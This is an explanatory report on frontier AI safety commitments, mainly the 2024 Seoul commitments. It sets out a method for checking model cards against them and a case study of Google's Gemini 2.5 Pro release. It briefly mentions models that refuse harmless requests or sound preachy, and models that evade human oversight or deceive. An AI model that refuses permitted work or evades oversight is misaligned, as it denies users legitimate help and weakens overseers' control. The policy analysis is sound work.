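# Checking AI Model Documentation Against Developers' Safety Frameworks and the Seoul Commitments

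## The promises, the documents and the people who compare them

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish documents about the safety of those models, and since 2023 many have promised governments that they will do so. These mostly voluntary promises cover frontier models, which are general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones available at the time. The companies agree to look for severe risks before releasing such a model and to be open about how they looked. Journalists, campaigners, legislators and researchers check whether companies keep their word by comparing the promises with what the companies publish and when.

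### Cards and frameworks

A model card or system card is the safety and capability document that a developer issues for one model. Google uses the term "model card", while OpenAI and Anthropic use "system card". Contents vary widely, but a full card covers what the model can do, where it fails, which dangerous abilities the developer tested for, how those tests went, and what safeguards the developer added before deployment (making the model available for use). Some developers put part of this material in a separate technical report. The term "model documentation" covers all of these documents.

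A safety framework is a developer's published, company-wide policy on severe risks. It states which risks the developer tests for, which results count as dangerous and how the developer will respond to them. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that also tests models, compares 12 such policies. Most of them contain capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that would pose a severe risk and call for new safeguards. The developer tests the model, compares the results with the thresholds and decides whether the model has crossed one.

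Suppose a developer's framework commits it to testing whether its models could give real help to someone with basic scientific training who is trying to make a biological weapon. A model that could do so crosses the framework's threshold, and the developer promises to respond with stronger filters on the model's answers and tighter security around its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy). The card for the next model should report which biology tests the developer ran, how the model scored, and whether the developer thinks the model crossed the threshold. If it did, the card should also describe the new filters and security. A reader with both documents can look for gaps, such as a risk in the framework with no matching test in the card, or a test score with no statement about whether the model crossed the threshold.

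A developer's documentation can only be checked against commitments its framework contains, though. All 12 policies in METR's comparison cover accountability and how the company will update the policy, but only nine cover how often it will evaluate its models, with Cohere, xAI and Nvidia the exceptions. If a developer has set no schedule, nobody can use its framework to show that it tested too rarely.

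### The pledges of 2023

AI companies have promised to publish documents of this kind since at least 21 July 2023, when the Biden White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, has a copy of the full fact sheet, titled *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The fact sheet lists eight pledges, two of which concern model documentation. The companies promised to have their systems tested before release, partly by independent experts. They also promised to report publicly on each system's capabilities, limitations and areas of appropriate and inappropriate use, including both security risks and effects on society such as bias. The fact sheet sets no deadline for these reports, so a company that published one six months after a launch would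 not clearly have broken its promise.

Eight more companies joined that September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. McKay reports in *Eight More AI Companies Commit to Voluntary National AI Safety Efforts* that the White House described the pledges as a bridge until government acted.

On 30 October 2023 the leaders of the G7 countries welcomed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, which came out of talks known as the Hiroshima AI Process. Their statement, which GovInfo (2023) reproduces, includes a plan to review and update the code. The official text, *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, offers "voluntary guidance" that emphasises risk assessment, transparency and security. It is easier to hold a company to the White House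 pledges, because named companies made them, whereas governments addressed the code to any organisation willing to endorse it.

### The Seoul commitments

The UK and South Korea hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, six months after the first summit in the series, at Bletchley Park in England. There they announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments). Nine of the first 16 signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The other seven were Zhipu.ai from China, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Mistral AI from France and Cohere from Canada. The UK government updated its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 7 February 2025 to add more organisations. MLex (2025) identified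 them as Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai, which brought the total to 20.

The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), groups the commitments under three outcomes:

- **Outcome 1, managing risk:** companies assess the risks of their frontier models, set thresholds for intolerable risk, and in the extreme do not develop or deploy a model whose risks they cannot keep below those thresholds.
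- **Outcome 2, accountability:** companies keep to these promises by assigning roles, responsibilities and enough resources inside the organisation.
- **Outcome 3, transparency:** companies are open with outsiders, including governments, about how they carry all this out, except where openness would increase risk or give away sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit.

At the same summit, 27 countries and the EU agreed a ministerial statement on severe risks. The law firm Freshfields gives as examples a model that helps malicious actors acquire chemical or biological weapons, or one that evades human oversight.

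Each company was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to show how it had met the commitments. The four late joiners signed up only days before the summit. By late 2025, METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, included frameworks from 12 signatories and listed six that had not published one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

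The Seoul Commitments give model cards less weight than safety frameworks. They repeat the White House pledge to report on capabilities and limitations almost word for word, but in the introductory paragraphs, as one of several "current best practices", and again without a date. The signatories therefore set themselves a deadline for the framework but not for the card. Many of the later disputes about late or missing cards stem from this difference.

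### Nobody to enforce them

The Seoul text does not provide for an enforcement body, penalties, a complaints procedure or a scheduled review. Outside scrutiny is optional, since companies need only explain how, "if at all", outsiders are involved in judging their adherence. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist then leading an international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the commitments but told Computer Weekly that other regulatory measures would have to accompany them.

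Two government institutes have some of the knowledge an enforcer would need, but the Seoul commitments do not give either one the job of ruling on whether a company has complied. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, tests frontier models for the British government. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the US AI Safety Institute. The Seoul signatories agreed to give trusted bodies, including their home governments, details they could not make public, so these institutes may well know more about a company's conduct than outside readers do.

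Feryal Clark, then a British minister at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, answered three parliamentary questions on this subject within a week in July 2025. In one reply, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Clark wrote, "We expect all signatories to the Seoul commitments to stand by their agreements," and added that UK AISI was in discussions with all major developers about implementing their frameworks. Clark gave nearly the same answer to a question about Google's compliance, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025), and welcomed Google's latest framework. Clark did not say in either reply whether any company had complied, or name any consequence for one that had not.

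Parts of the voluntary regime became law in 2025 and 2026. IDPC's *European Commission publishes full list of AI companies* explains that developers of general-purpose models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following a July 2025 code of practice. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

### What governments and companies have agreed since

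Later agreements have added to the Seoul commitments without replacing them. India hosted the fourth summit in the series in New Delhi in February 2026, and Brookings (2026) saw its organising idea shift from safety to the spread and use of AI. At the summit, 13 Indian and foreign developers made the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* (2026) describes these as pledges on evaluations in many languages and research on how people use AI in practice. These pledges are useful, but they do not renew the Seoul pledges on severe risks.

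On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (by then part of SpaceX) signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, empower an internal team to make sure the controls work, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee receive the reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it had no enforcement mechanism, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

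*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) gives the dates that the White House published for these steps in early December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place and should aim to have held a meeting of the board committee. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The accord offers less than Seoul did to anyone who relies on public documents. Outsiders can check whether a company has announced its roadmap on time, but the reports in the four layers go to the company's own board, and the public may never see them.

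The clearest link back to Seoul is the Paris Declaration of 9 November 2026, whose signatories cite the Seoul commitments by name, among other efforts, as groundwork for cooperation. According to the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators, though only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also commit to build in ways of shutting a model down, including during training and internal use. Governments and companies jointly agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format, which would make it much easier to compare one company's documentation with another's.

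The declaration only partly renews the Seoul commitments, however. Nine companies signed it, but only five of them (Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI) are among the 20 that made the Seoul commitments. The Seoul signatories that did not sign it include Google, Meta, Amazon, xAI, Nvidia and all the Chinese companies. The nine governments include the UK but not the United States or South Korea, which co-hosted the 2024 summit with the UK.

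The newest text is the Dumfries House Principles, which the Ditchley Foundation, a British convening body, published on 4 December 2026 after talks that King Charles started in September. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI are among the companies behind the ten principles. In *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), the foundation says it does not aim to prescribe a regulatory system. A promise to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" is also hard to test against a publication date or a table of results.

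### Who does the comparing

When the Seoul commitments were new, a forum post, available in audio on Podbean, praised them but complained that people noted only that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had safety plans and other companies did not. Almost nobody, it said, paid attention to what the existing frameworks contained or whether companies followed them. Several kinds of people have since begun to examine the frameworks and companies' compliance with them.

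Journalists are well placed to notice a missing card because they write about a model on the day it comes out. They can ask the company where the card is, and the answer becomes part of the public record. Campaign groups tend to build and press a longer case against one company. Two examples are PauseAI, which wants an international halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems, and The Midas Project, an American watchdog that tracks whether AI companies keep their promises. Legislators can ask questions that a minister has to answer, though the answers may be as thin as Clark's were.

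Academics and nonprofits are slower but usually cover more. Some study the promises. Wilhelm (2025), from a governance research group at Purdue University, did this for the Seoul text in *AI Policy Corner*. Others collect every signatory's framework, as METR does, or grade many companies against one set of criteria.

The checkers have different aims. PauseAI wants the companies to stop, while METR tests models with some of those companies' cooperation. Their conclusions are therefore worth reading with some care, but their aims matter less for the underlying facts, because anyone can check the same documents to see whether a card was late or a test is missing. The harder problem is that most of the checkers have only those documents. They can't watch a company run its tests, so they need to state each promise in a form that a published document could show to be kept or broken.

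## How a promise is turned into a question documents can answer

Political scientists have long had a similar problem with election manifestos, because much of what parties promise is too vague for anyone to judge later whether they delivered it. *The fulfillment of parties’ election pledges* (Thomson et al., 2016) compared parties in 12 countries and counted only commitments detailed enough for researchers to test after the election. People who check AI companies also have to separate testable commitments from vague ones, but they have less evidence than researchers who study governments, whose laws and budgets are public.

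### Six questions about the wording

The method takes one clause at a time. Before looking at what the company did, the checker answers six questions:

1. Which models does the clause cover?
2. What must the company do: test, decide, publish or explain?
3. By what date or event must it act?
4. What content would satisfy the clause?
5. Which exceptions can the company use?
6. What public evidence would settle the matter?

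The checker consults the record only after that, and gives a verdict of kept, broken, or cannot be determined. This order matters because a checker who already knows that a company published late can easily read a deadline into the clause.

The easiest clause to check in the Seoul text is the promise of a safety framework. It binds each signatory as a company, so the first question hardly arises. Each signatory promised, without exceptions, to publish a framework "focused on severe risks" by the Paris summit of February 2025, and the evidence is on the signatories' own websites. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) could therefore state without qualification that eight of the 20 signatories had not honoured the promise. However, METR's list from about the same time named only six. The disagreement is probably over the fourth question, what counts as a framework,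 since the date is clear.

The second question makes most clauses harder to check. If a company promised to publish something by a certain day, silence after that day is evidence that it broke the promise, but silence proves very little about a promise to do something internally. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) faced this problem when they built a scoring rubric from the 2023 pledges for *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* Only one of the eight pledges commits companies to public reporting, so a company could have kept the other seven without leaving any public trace.

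Even with the pledges broken into 30 yes-or-no items, two of the researchers, scoring independently, agreed on only 363 of 480 scores (75.6%). Ambiguous wording was a main source of the disagreement. One person who judges a whole pledge at once and concludes that a developer broke it is unlikely to be more reliable.

### Which models count

The White House pledges exist in two versions with different scopes. The first seven companies signed *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) in July. Its pledges about particular models cover only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and its examples of that frontier include GPT-4 and Claude 2. The eight companies that joined in September signed *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), which covers any model more powerful than the signing company's own best. The Seoul signatories used a third test, the "match or exceed"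 definition of a frontier model.

The Seoul commitments cover a new model that only matches the best rival, but the July 2023 pledges do not. The September pledges cover such a model if it is its developer's strongest so far.

None of these texts specifies how to measure overall power or who decides, so in practice the company decides first. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, and a spokesperson told TechCrunch that "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model" (statement reproduced in AllSides, 2025). According to CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*, OpenAI also pointed to a 2023 post that used the July wording about the "current industry frontier". OpenAI had advertised GPT-4.1 as better than some of its own models on certain tests, particularly in programming. That is well short of beating the whole industry overall, so a checker who applies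 the July text would probably have to accept OpenAI's reply. The answer is less clear under the Seoul test, because a model only has to match the best.

A model that a promise doesn't cover may still be risky. CyberScoop reported that SplxAI, a security-testing company, ran more than 1,000 simulated cases and found that GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off-topic and allow intentional misuse.

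The best public evidence of whether a promise covers a particular model is often the company's own advertising. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, judged that the White House pledge "almost certainly" covered Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google had promoted it as its most capable model yet and said it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". A company that makes such claims at launch can't easily argue later that the model is too ordinary to need a report.

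California's legislators set a numerical threshold instead. SB 53, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, including later fine-tuning. The threshold is exact, but developers do not have to publish their training compute in their reports, so outsiders may have to estimate it. The legislators seem to have seen this problem, because from January 2027 a state department must review the definition every year and consider, among other things, whether people other than the developer can verify who is covered.

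### Testing before release is a different promise from publishing

In paragraph I of the Seoul commitments, companies promise to assess the risks of a frontier model "before deploying" it. This deadline applies to the assessment, not to any document about it. A company that tested thoroughly, launched, and published its results two months later would have kept this promise.

A model card can therefore show compliance more easily than it can show a breach. A card published on launch day with test results is good evidence that the company assessed at least some risks in time. A card published a month later does not prove that the company failed to do so, because it may have run the tests before launch and published the results late. To show a breach, a checker would need something like an admission from the company or a card that dates all the tests after the launch. The paragraph also sets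 no minimum amount of testing. Assessments "should consider" the model's capabilities, its context and how well the safeguards work, but a brief look at each would arguably be enough.

### "As appropriate"

The phrase "as appropriate" appears four times in the Seoul text. It qualifies the commitments to assess risks before and during training, consider the results of internal and external evaluations, take advice from home governments on thresholds, and share confidential details with trusted bodies.

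Suppose a company launches a frontier model that nobody outside the company has tested. To show that the company broke its promise on evaluations, a checker would have to show that outside testing was appropriate for this model. The text doesn't define "as appropriate" or say who decides, so the company decides for itself, and any choice it makes complies. The promise would be weak even without that phrase, since a company can "consider" outside results without commissioning any.

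The drafters may have had good reasons for the hedge. Before training there is no finished model to examine, and some home governments may have no institute able to test one. A checker can sometimes use a firmer promise from elsewhere as the standard, such as a commitment in the company's own framework to outside testing whenever a model comes near a threshold. Without such a promise, the verdict has to be "cannot be determined", however bad the omission looks.

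### Transparency with exceptions, and explanations "if at all"

In paragraph VII the signatories promise "public transparency" about paragraphs I to VI, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets. The exception for risk is sensible, because a full account of how a model helped with a dangerous pathogen would be unsafe to publish. But a company need not say when it uses either exception, so if a card contains no biology results, a reader cannot tell whether the company withheld them for safety, withheld them out of embarrassment or never ran the tests.

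A company that published nothing about paragraphs I to VI would be in breach, since it could not plausibly argue that every sentence would be dangerous or commercially sensitive. If it published something, a reader cannot firmly establish from the documents whether it kept the commitment. SB 53 is stricter, because a developer that redacts a required document must describe the character of the redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and must keep the full version for five years.

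In paragraph VIII, companies promise to explain "how, if at all," governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing the risks of their models, the adequacy of their framework and their adherence to it. The paragraph has no confidentiality exception of its own. Because of the words "if at all," a company may answer that no outsider took part, but it still has to give an answer.

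Paragraph VIII would be the most testable of the eight if the drafters had written how often a company must explain the role of outsiders. Each new model may need its own explanation, in which case a company breaks the promise if it launches a model and never mentions outsiders. Or one general statement in the framework may cover every model until the company changes it. The wording, "their AI models and systems", fits both readings, so a careful checker gives a verdict under each. Nolan and Kahn hedged in a similar way when they wrote that Google was "potentially" in violation for not answering questions about government testing.

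### A pledge to report, with no date

The undated Seoul pledge to "publicly report" does not specify a document either. The White House version is more detailed. Companies that signed it promised to publish reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope", so each such release needs one. The reports should cover:

- the safety evaluations the company conducted, including those for dangerous capabilities where disclosure is responsible;
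- limitations that affect what the model is suitable for;
- effects on societal risks such as fairness and bias;
- the results of adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) that the company used to judge whether the model was fit to deploy.

A checker can go through a model card with that list in hand. "Significant" is undefined, but the larger gap is the date.

One can fairly argue that the report is due on release day. In the White House text, companies acknowledge that "users should understand the known capabilities and limitations" of the systems they use, and users cannot do so from a report that comes out weeks later. The opposing argument is that the Seoul drafters set deadlines where they wanted them, for the framework and for risk assessment, and set none for reporting. The second argument seems stronger as a strict reading of the wording, but the first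 better describes what the public could reasonably have expected.

On the strict reading, a company breaks a promise with no deadline only if it refuses to report, or perhaps if it retires the model without reporting. OpenAI gave no sign of planning a report on GPT-4.1, so the dispute was about whether the promise covered the model, not whether the report was late.

The White House pledges may also expire, because companies intended them to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues" came into force. Since January 2026, a company could argue that California's SB 53 has replaced the reporting pledge. That argument is incomplete at best, because the California reports cover catastrophic risks, not fairness or bias.

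### The clauses about frameworks

Paragraphs II, III and IV largely describe what a framework should contain: thresholds, an explanation of how the company chose them, examples of intolerable situations, a way of choosing safeguards, and a process for models that reach a threshold. A reader can see whether these are present, but judging whether they are any good is harder.

Paragraph IV also contains the strongest promise in the text, to hold back a model whose risks stay too high, but the company assesses those risks itself. An outsider could probably prove a breach only if the company published a finding that the risks were too high and then released the model anyway. The promises of continual investment in safety work (paragraph V) and "sufficient resources" (paragraph VI) include no amounts to check documents against.

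Companies can also change their approach. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) lists unilateral revision and reliance on self-reporting among the weaknesses of voluntary commitments. The Seoul signatories promised to announce such changes publicly and give their reasons, and a checker who has saved dated copies of a framework can test whether they did. The copies also let the checker compare each model fairly, against the framework in force on the day it launched.

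The six questions give these results for each clause:

| Clause | What companies promise | Deadline | Can a document check settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul, introduction | Publish a safety framework on severe risks | Paris summit, February 2025 | Yes |
| Seoul, introduction | Announce changes of approach, with reasons | None | Mostly, by comparing saved versions |
| Seoul, introduction | Publicly report capabilities, limitations and uses | None | Whether a report exists, yes; whether it is late, no |
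| Seoul, I | Assess a model's risks | Before deployment | It can support "kept" but rarely prove "broken" |
| Seoul, I | Consider internal and external evaluations "as appropriate" | None | No |
| Seoul, II | Set thresholds, explain them and give examples | Same as the framework | Yes for their presence; no for government input |
| Seoul, III | Explain how the company will choose and apply safeguards | Same as the framework | Yes for its presence |
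| Seoul, IV | Set out a process for models that reach a threshold | Same as the framework | Yes for its presence |
| Seoul, IV | Hold back a model whose risks stay too high | Before development or deployment continues | Only if the company publishes a finding against itself |
| Seoul, V | Keep investing in safety work | Continuous | No |
| Seoul, VI | Assign roles and sufficient resources | None | Roles, if the company publishes them; resources, no |
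| Seoul, VII | Be transparent about I to VI, with exceptions | None | Only if the company publishes nothing |
| Seoul, VIII | Explain what part outsiders play, if any | None | Yes, once the checker picks a reading: per model or once |
| White House, pledge 6 | Publish a report for each significant new release in scope | None | Content, yes; lateness, no; scope, often disputed |

### Letter and spirit

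A company breaks the letter of a promise when its conduct contradicts the words under every fair reading. It breaks the spirit when its conduct defeats the promise's purpose but fits the words, or can't be shown to contradict them. PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* alleges that Google breached the "spirit" of paragraph I and committed an "explicit" breach of paragraph VIII over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google told TIME that it was fulfilling its commitments. By the six questions, "spirit" is the right word for the first charge. The second is a breach of the letter only if companies must provide an explanation for every model.

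A company can breach the letter of a commitment without breaching its spirit, or the reverse. For example, one that published an excellent framework a week after the Paris summit would have missed the deadline but done little harm to the spirit of the commitment. A company that mentions "external testers" in a model card without naming them or describing their work may satisfy the letter of paragraph VIII and still tell the public almost nothing.

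A charge that a company broke the spirit of a promise takes an extra step, because the critic has to show what the promise was for, but this doesn't necessarily make the charge weaker. The best evidence of that purpose is in the text itself, such as the line about what users should understand. A company can answer a charge about the letter of a promise by producing a document, but it can answer one about the spirit only by arguing, and readers will disagree about which side made the better case.

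### One clause rewritten

SB 53 is a useful example of a testable clause. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with," deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model. A system card counts as this report if it has the required contents. Large developers must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. National Law Review lists the duty to publish among the obligations already in effect.

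The definition of "deploy" may have a loophole. It excludes access that a developer gives others mainly for developing or evaluating the model, so a company might argue that a public "experimental" release meant to gather feedback does not count as deployment.

With that loophole closed, the Seoul pledge to "publicly report" could read:

> The company will publish a model card on its website for each general-purpose model it releases under a new name or version number. It will publish the card no later than the day members of the public can first use the model, including in a preview or experimental release. The card will state: (a) the date of first public access; (b) for each severe risk in the company's safety framework, the tests the company ran, their dates and their results; (c) whether the model reached any threshold in the framework; (d) the model's known limitations and unsuitable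 uses; (e) the name of each outside body that tested the model, and whether it did so before or after release, or the word "none"; and (f) each required item the company left out, and why.

Readers can check most of this just by reading documents online and comparing dates. The test dates in (b) would also provide the evidence missing for paragraph I, and (e) would specify how often a company has to explain the role of outsiders.

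The rewrite has drawbacks. Tying the duty to names and version numbers avoids arguments about what is "frontier", but it would require full cards for minor updates, and a company could get around it by changing a model without changing its version number. A fixed date might push safety staff to rush their tests or write thinner cards. Allowing a month after release would ease that pressure, but people would use the model for that month without the information.

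A list of fields can also encourage companies to complete each field without considering what the pledge was meant to cover. The original pledge is broad enough to include dangers nobody has thought of yet, but field (b) covers only the risks already in the company's framework. And because the duty begins with public access, it doesn't cover the period when only the company's own staff use the model. California handles that period separately, through regular confidential summaries to a state office.

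Wang and colleagues argue that commitments can be both readable and precise if an appendix contains the details and states what evidence would be enough. This answers the complaint that precision makes a text too long for the public, but it does not address the loss of support, which is the hardest drawback to estimate. Sixteen companies accepted the Seoul wording at the outset, perhaps partly because it left them so much room, and some might have refused a clause with a date in it.

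## Gemini 2.5 Pro and the letter from UK parliamentarians

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a model card. A five-month dispute followed and led to an open letter in which 63 British parliamentarians accused the company of failing to honour the Seoul commitments. The case suits a clause-by-clause check because Google publicly explained itself several times and anyone can compare the successive versions of the model card.

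PauseAI compiled a dated timeline of the release. With dates from press reports, Parliament and Google's own documents added, it runs as follows:

| Date in 2025 | Days since release | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | 0 | Google opens the model to the public as "experimental", with no safety document |
| 2 April | 8 | Google tells Fortune that a report and model cards are "forthcoming" |
| 3 April | 9 | Google tells TechCrunch why there is no card |
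| 9 April | 15 | Fortune reports that Google has not answered questions about government testing |
| 16 April | 22 | Google publishes a short card for the "preview" version |
| 28 April | 34 | Google publishes a longer card with results on dangerous capabilities |
| Late June | About 90 | Google publishes a longer technical report |
| 7 July | 104 | A minister answers a parliamentary question about the model |
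| 29 August | 157 | PauseAI UK publishes the parliamentarians' letter |

The publication delay, from first public access to first safety document, was 22 days.

### Google's explanation in April

Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch on 3 April that the model had no card because the release was "experimental". In TIME's account of the interview, Doshi described such releases as a limited way to collect feedback and improve a model before its production launch. Doshi added that Google had already run safety tests and would publish a card about them at that launch.

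The day before, Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, had given Fortune a similar statement, saying the model had been through "pre-release testing, including internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations". The company did not answer when Nolan and Kahn asked whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model. Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, told them that companies unable to keep even their most basic transparency promises were clearly releasing models too quickly.

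### What the first card contained

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), dated 16 April, has seven numbered pages and a cover. Much of it has little to do with safety. Google described the training data in general terms, praised the efficiency of its chips, and filled a page with benchmark scores for its own model and rivals from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek.

The safety section is about two pages long. Google listed the kinds of test it had run: automated and human evaluations during training, red teaming (adversarial testing), "assurance evaluations" by staff outside the development team, and evaluations under its Frontier Safety Framework. An internal council had reviewed the findings and made the release decisions.

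The card gives far fewer results than this list suggests. It reports five automated scores, each as a change from Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older model. Violations of Google's content policies in text, for instance, fell by 3.6 percentage points. Google did not publish the older model's violation rate, so a reader can't work out how often the new one violated the policies. The main safety limitations Google named were that the model sometimes refused harmless requests and could sound "preachy". The card has no results on weapons or hacking, although it names the framework that covers them, and it does not mention testers from outside the company.

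Bankston called the documentation "meager" and offered two explanations, reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025). Google might not have finished its safety testing before the release, or even by mid-April. Or it might have finished and adopted a new policy of withholding results until the model had reached all its users. The second explanation is hard to reconcile with TIME's report that Google had rolled the model out to all its free users, hundreds of millions of people, days before Doshi's interview.

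A Google spokesperson told Kahn and Nolan that any suggestion the company had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate", and said a fuller safety report would come "once per model family". Bankston also saw a danger in that schedule, because developers often fine-tune a model for a purpose such as coding or cybersecurity, and the result can behave very differently from the original. One report per family might leave those versions without published results.

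*Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025) includes the views of two other critics, who were concerned with what outsiders could verify. Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, said Google had released too little information, too late, for anyone to check whether it was meeting its public safety commitments. Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, noted that Google had last published results of dangerous-capability tests in June 2024, for a model it had announced that February. By that measure, the problem predated Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google had also just announced a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, without a report, though a spokesperson said one was "coming soon".

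### What the revisions added

Google published a 17-page card on 28 April, at least 34 days after people began using the model, which answered part of this criticism. It revised the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 9 May to cover a new version of the model. In the revised card, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached none of the framework's thresholds but had triggered an early warning for help with cyberattacks. Google thought a revised model might reach that threshold within the next few months, and said it was speeding up work on its safeguards.

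The May card also gives new scores for the March model on the five automated tests. All figures are changes from Gemini 1.5 Pro, in percentage points. A decrease is an improvement on the first three tests, and an increase is an improvement on the last two.

| Automated test | Card of 16 April | Card of 9 May |
|---|---|---|
| Policy violations, text | −3.6 | −7.0 |
| Policy violations, several languages | −2.1 | −2.14 |
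| Policy violations, image to text | −4.2 | −0.8 |
| Tone of refusals | +5.7 | +5.7 |
| Following instructions while staying safe | +12.6 | +4.3 |

Google explained that it had improved its tests and that the new figures were not directly comparable with those in earlier cards. Such changes are normal, and Google was open about this one. But the reported improvement in following instructions had shrunk by about two-thirds, and the one for images by about four-fifths, even though neither the model nor the baseline had changed, so readers could not have learned much from the April figures.

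A footnote in the May card is more relevant to the dispute. In it, Google explained that the model it had previously called "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" was the one it now called "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)". The benchmark scores in the April card also came from a version labelled "exp-03-25". The April card therefore described, under a new name, the model the public had been using since March.

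### A minister's answer and a letter

PauseAI called a protest for 30 June and predicted in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* that it would be the group's biggest yet, with more than 100 people. On 2 July an MP asked the technology secretary what assessment he had made of Google's compliance with the Seoul commitments "in relation to its Gemini 2.5 Pro model". Feryal Clark replied five days later. In the reply, which Parallel Parliament reproduces, she repeated the government's general line on the Seoul commitments and did not mention Gemini 2.5 Pro. Clark welcomed a newer framework, notable for its attention to deceptive AI models, which had no bearing on what Google did in March.

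PauseAI UK organised the letter that followed, and its volunteers emailed their MPs to ask them to sign. Press reports on 29 August gave 60 signatories, while the page for the *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) gives 63, from more than ten parties. Only about one in five sat in the House of Commons. The others were members of the House of Lords, including two bishops, and of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The best-known signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, who campaigns on digital rights.

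The signatories told Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, that the company had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the transparency that paragraph VIII required. They also quoted from paragraphs I and VII. Then they asked Google to do three things:

1. define "deployment" so that a publicly accessible model counts as deployed;
2. publish a specific timeline for the safety reports on all future models;
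3. state for each release which government agencies and independent third parties are involved in testing, and exactly when they test.

The letter is imprecise in two places. According to the signatories, Google had promised to test models before deployment "with input from" independent evaluators as appropriate, but under paragraph I companies are only expected to *consider* the results of outside evaluations as appropriate. The signatories also wrote that the first card appeared "a month later", but it appeared after 22 days. "A month" is more accurate for the longer card of 28 April.

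TIME and *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) both report Google's response. A spokesperson said that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that UK AISI and other third parties had tested its models, including Gemini 2.5. The statement did not define deployment or give a timetable.

### Whether an experimental release is a deployment

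The Seoul text does not define "deploy", so each company that signed it could adopt its own definition. Google's has some merit, because a developer learns things from real users that it can't learn in a laboratory, and a card for an unfinished model may soon be out of date. For example, Google released a new version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in early May, six weeks after the first.

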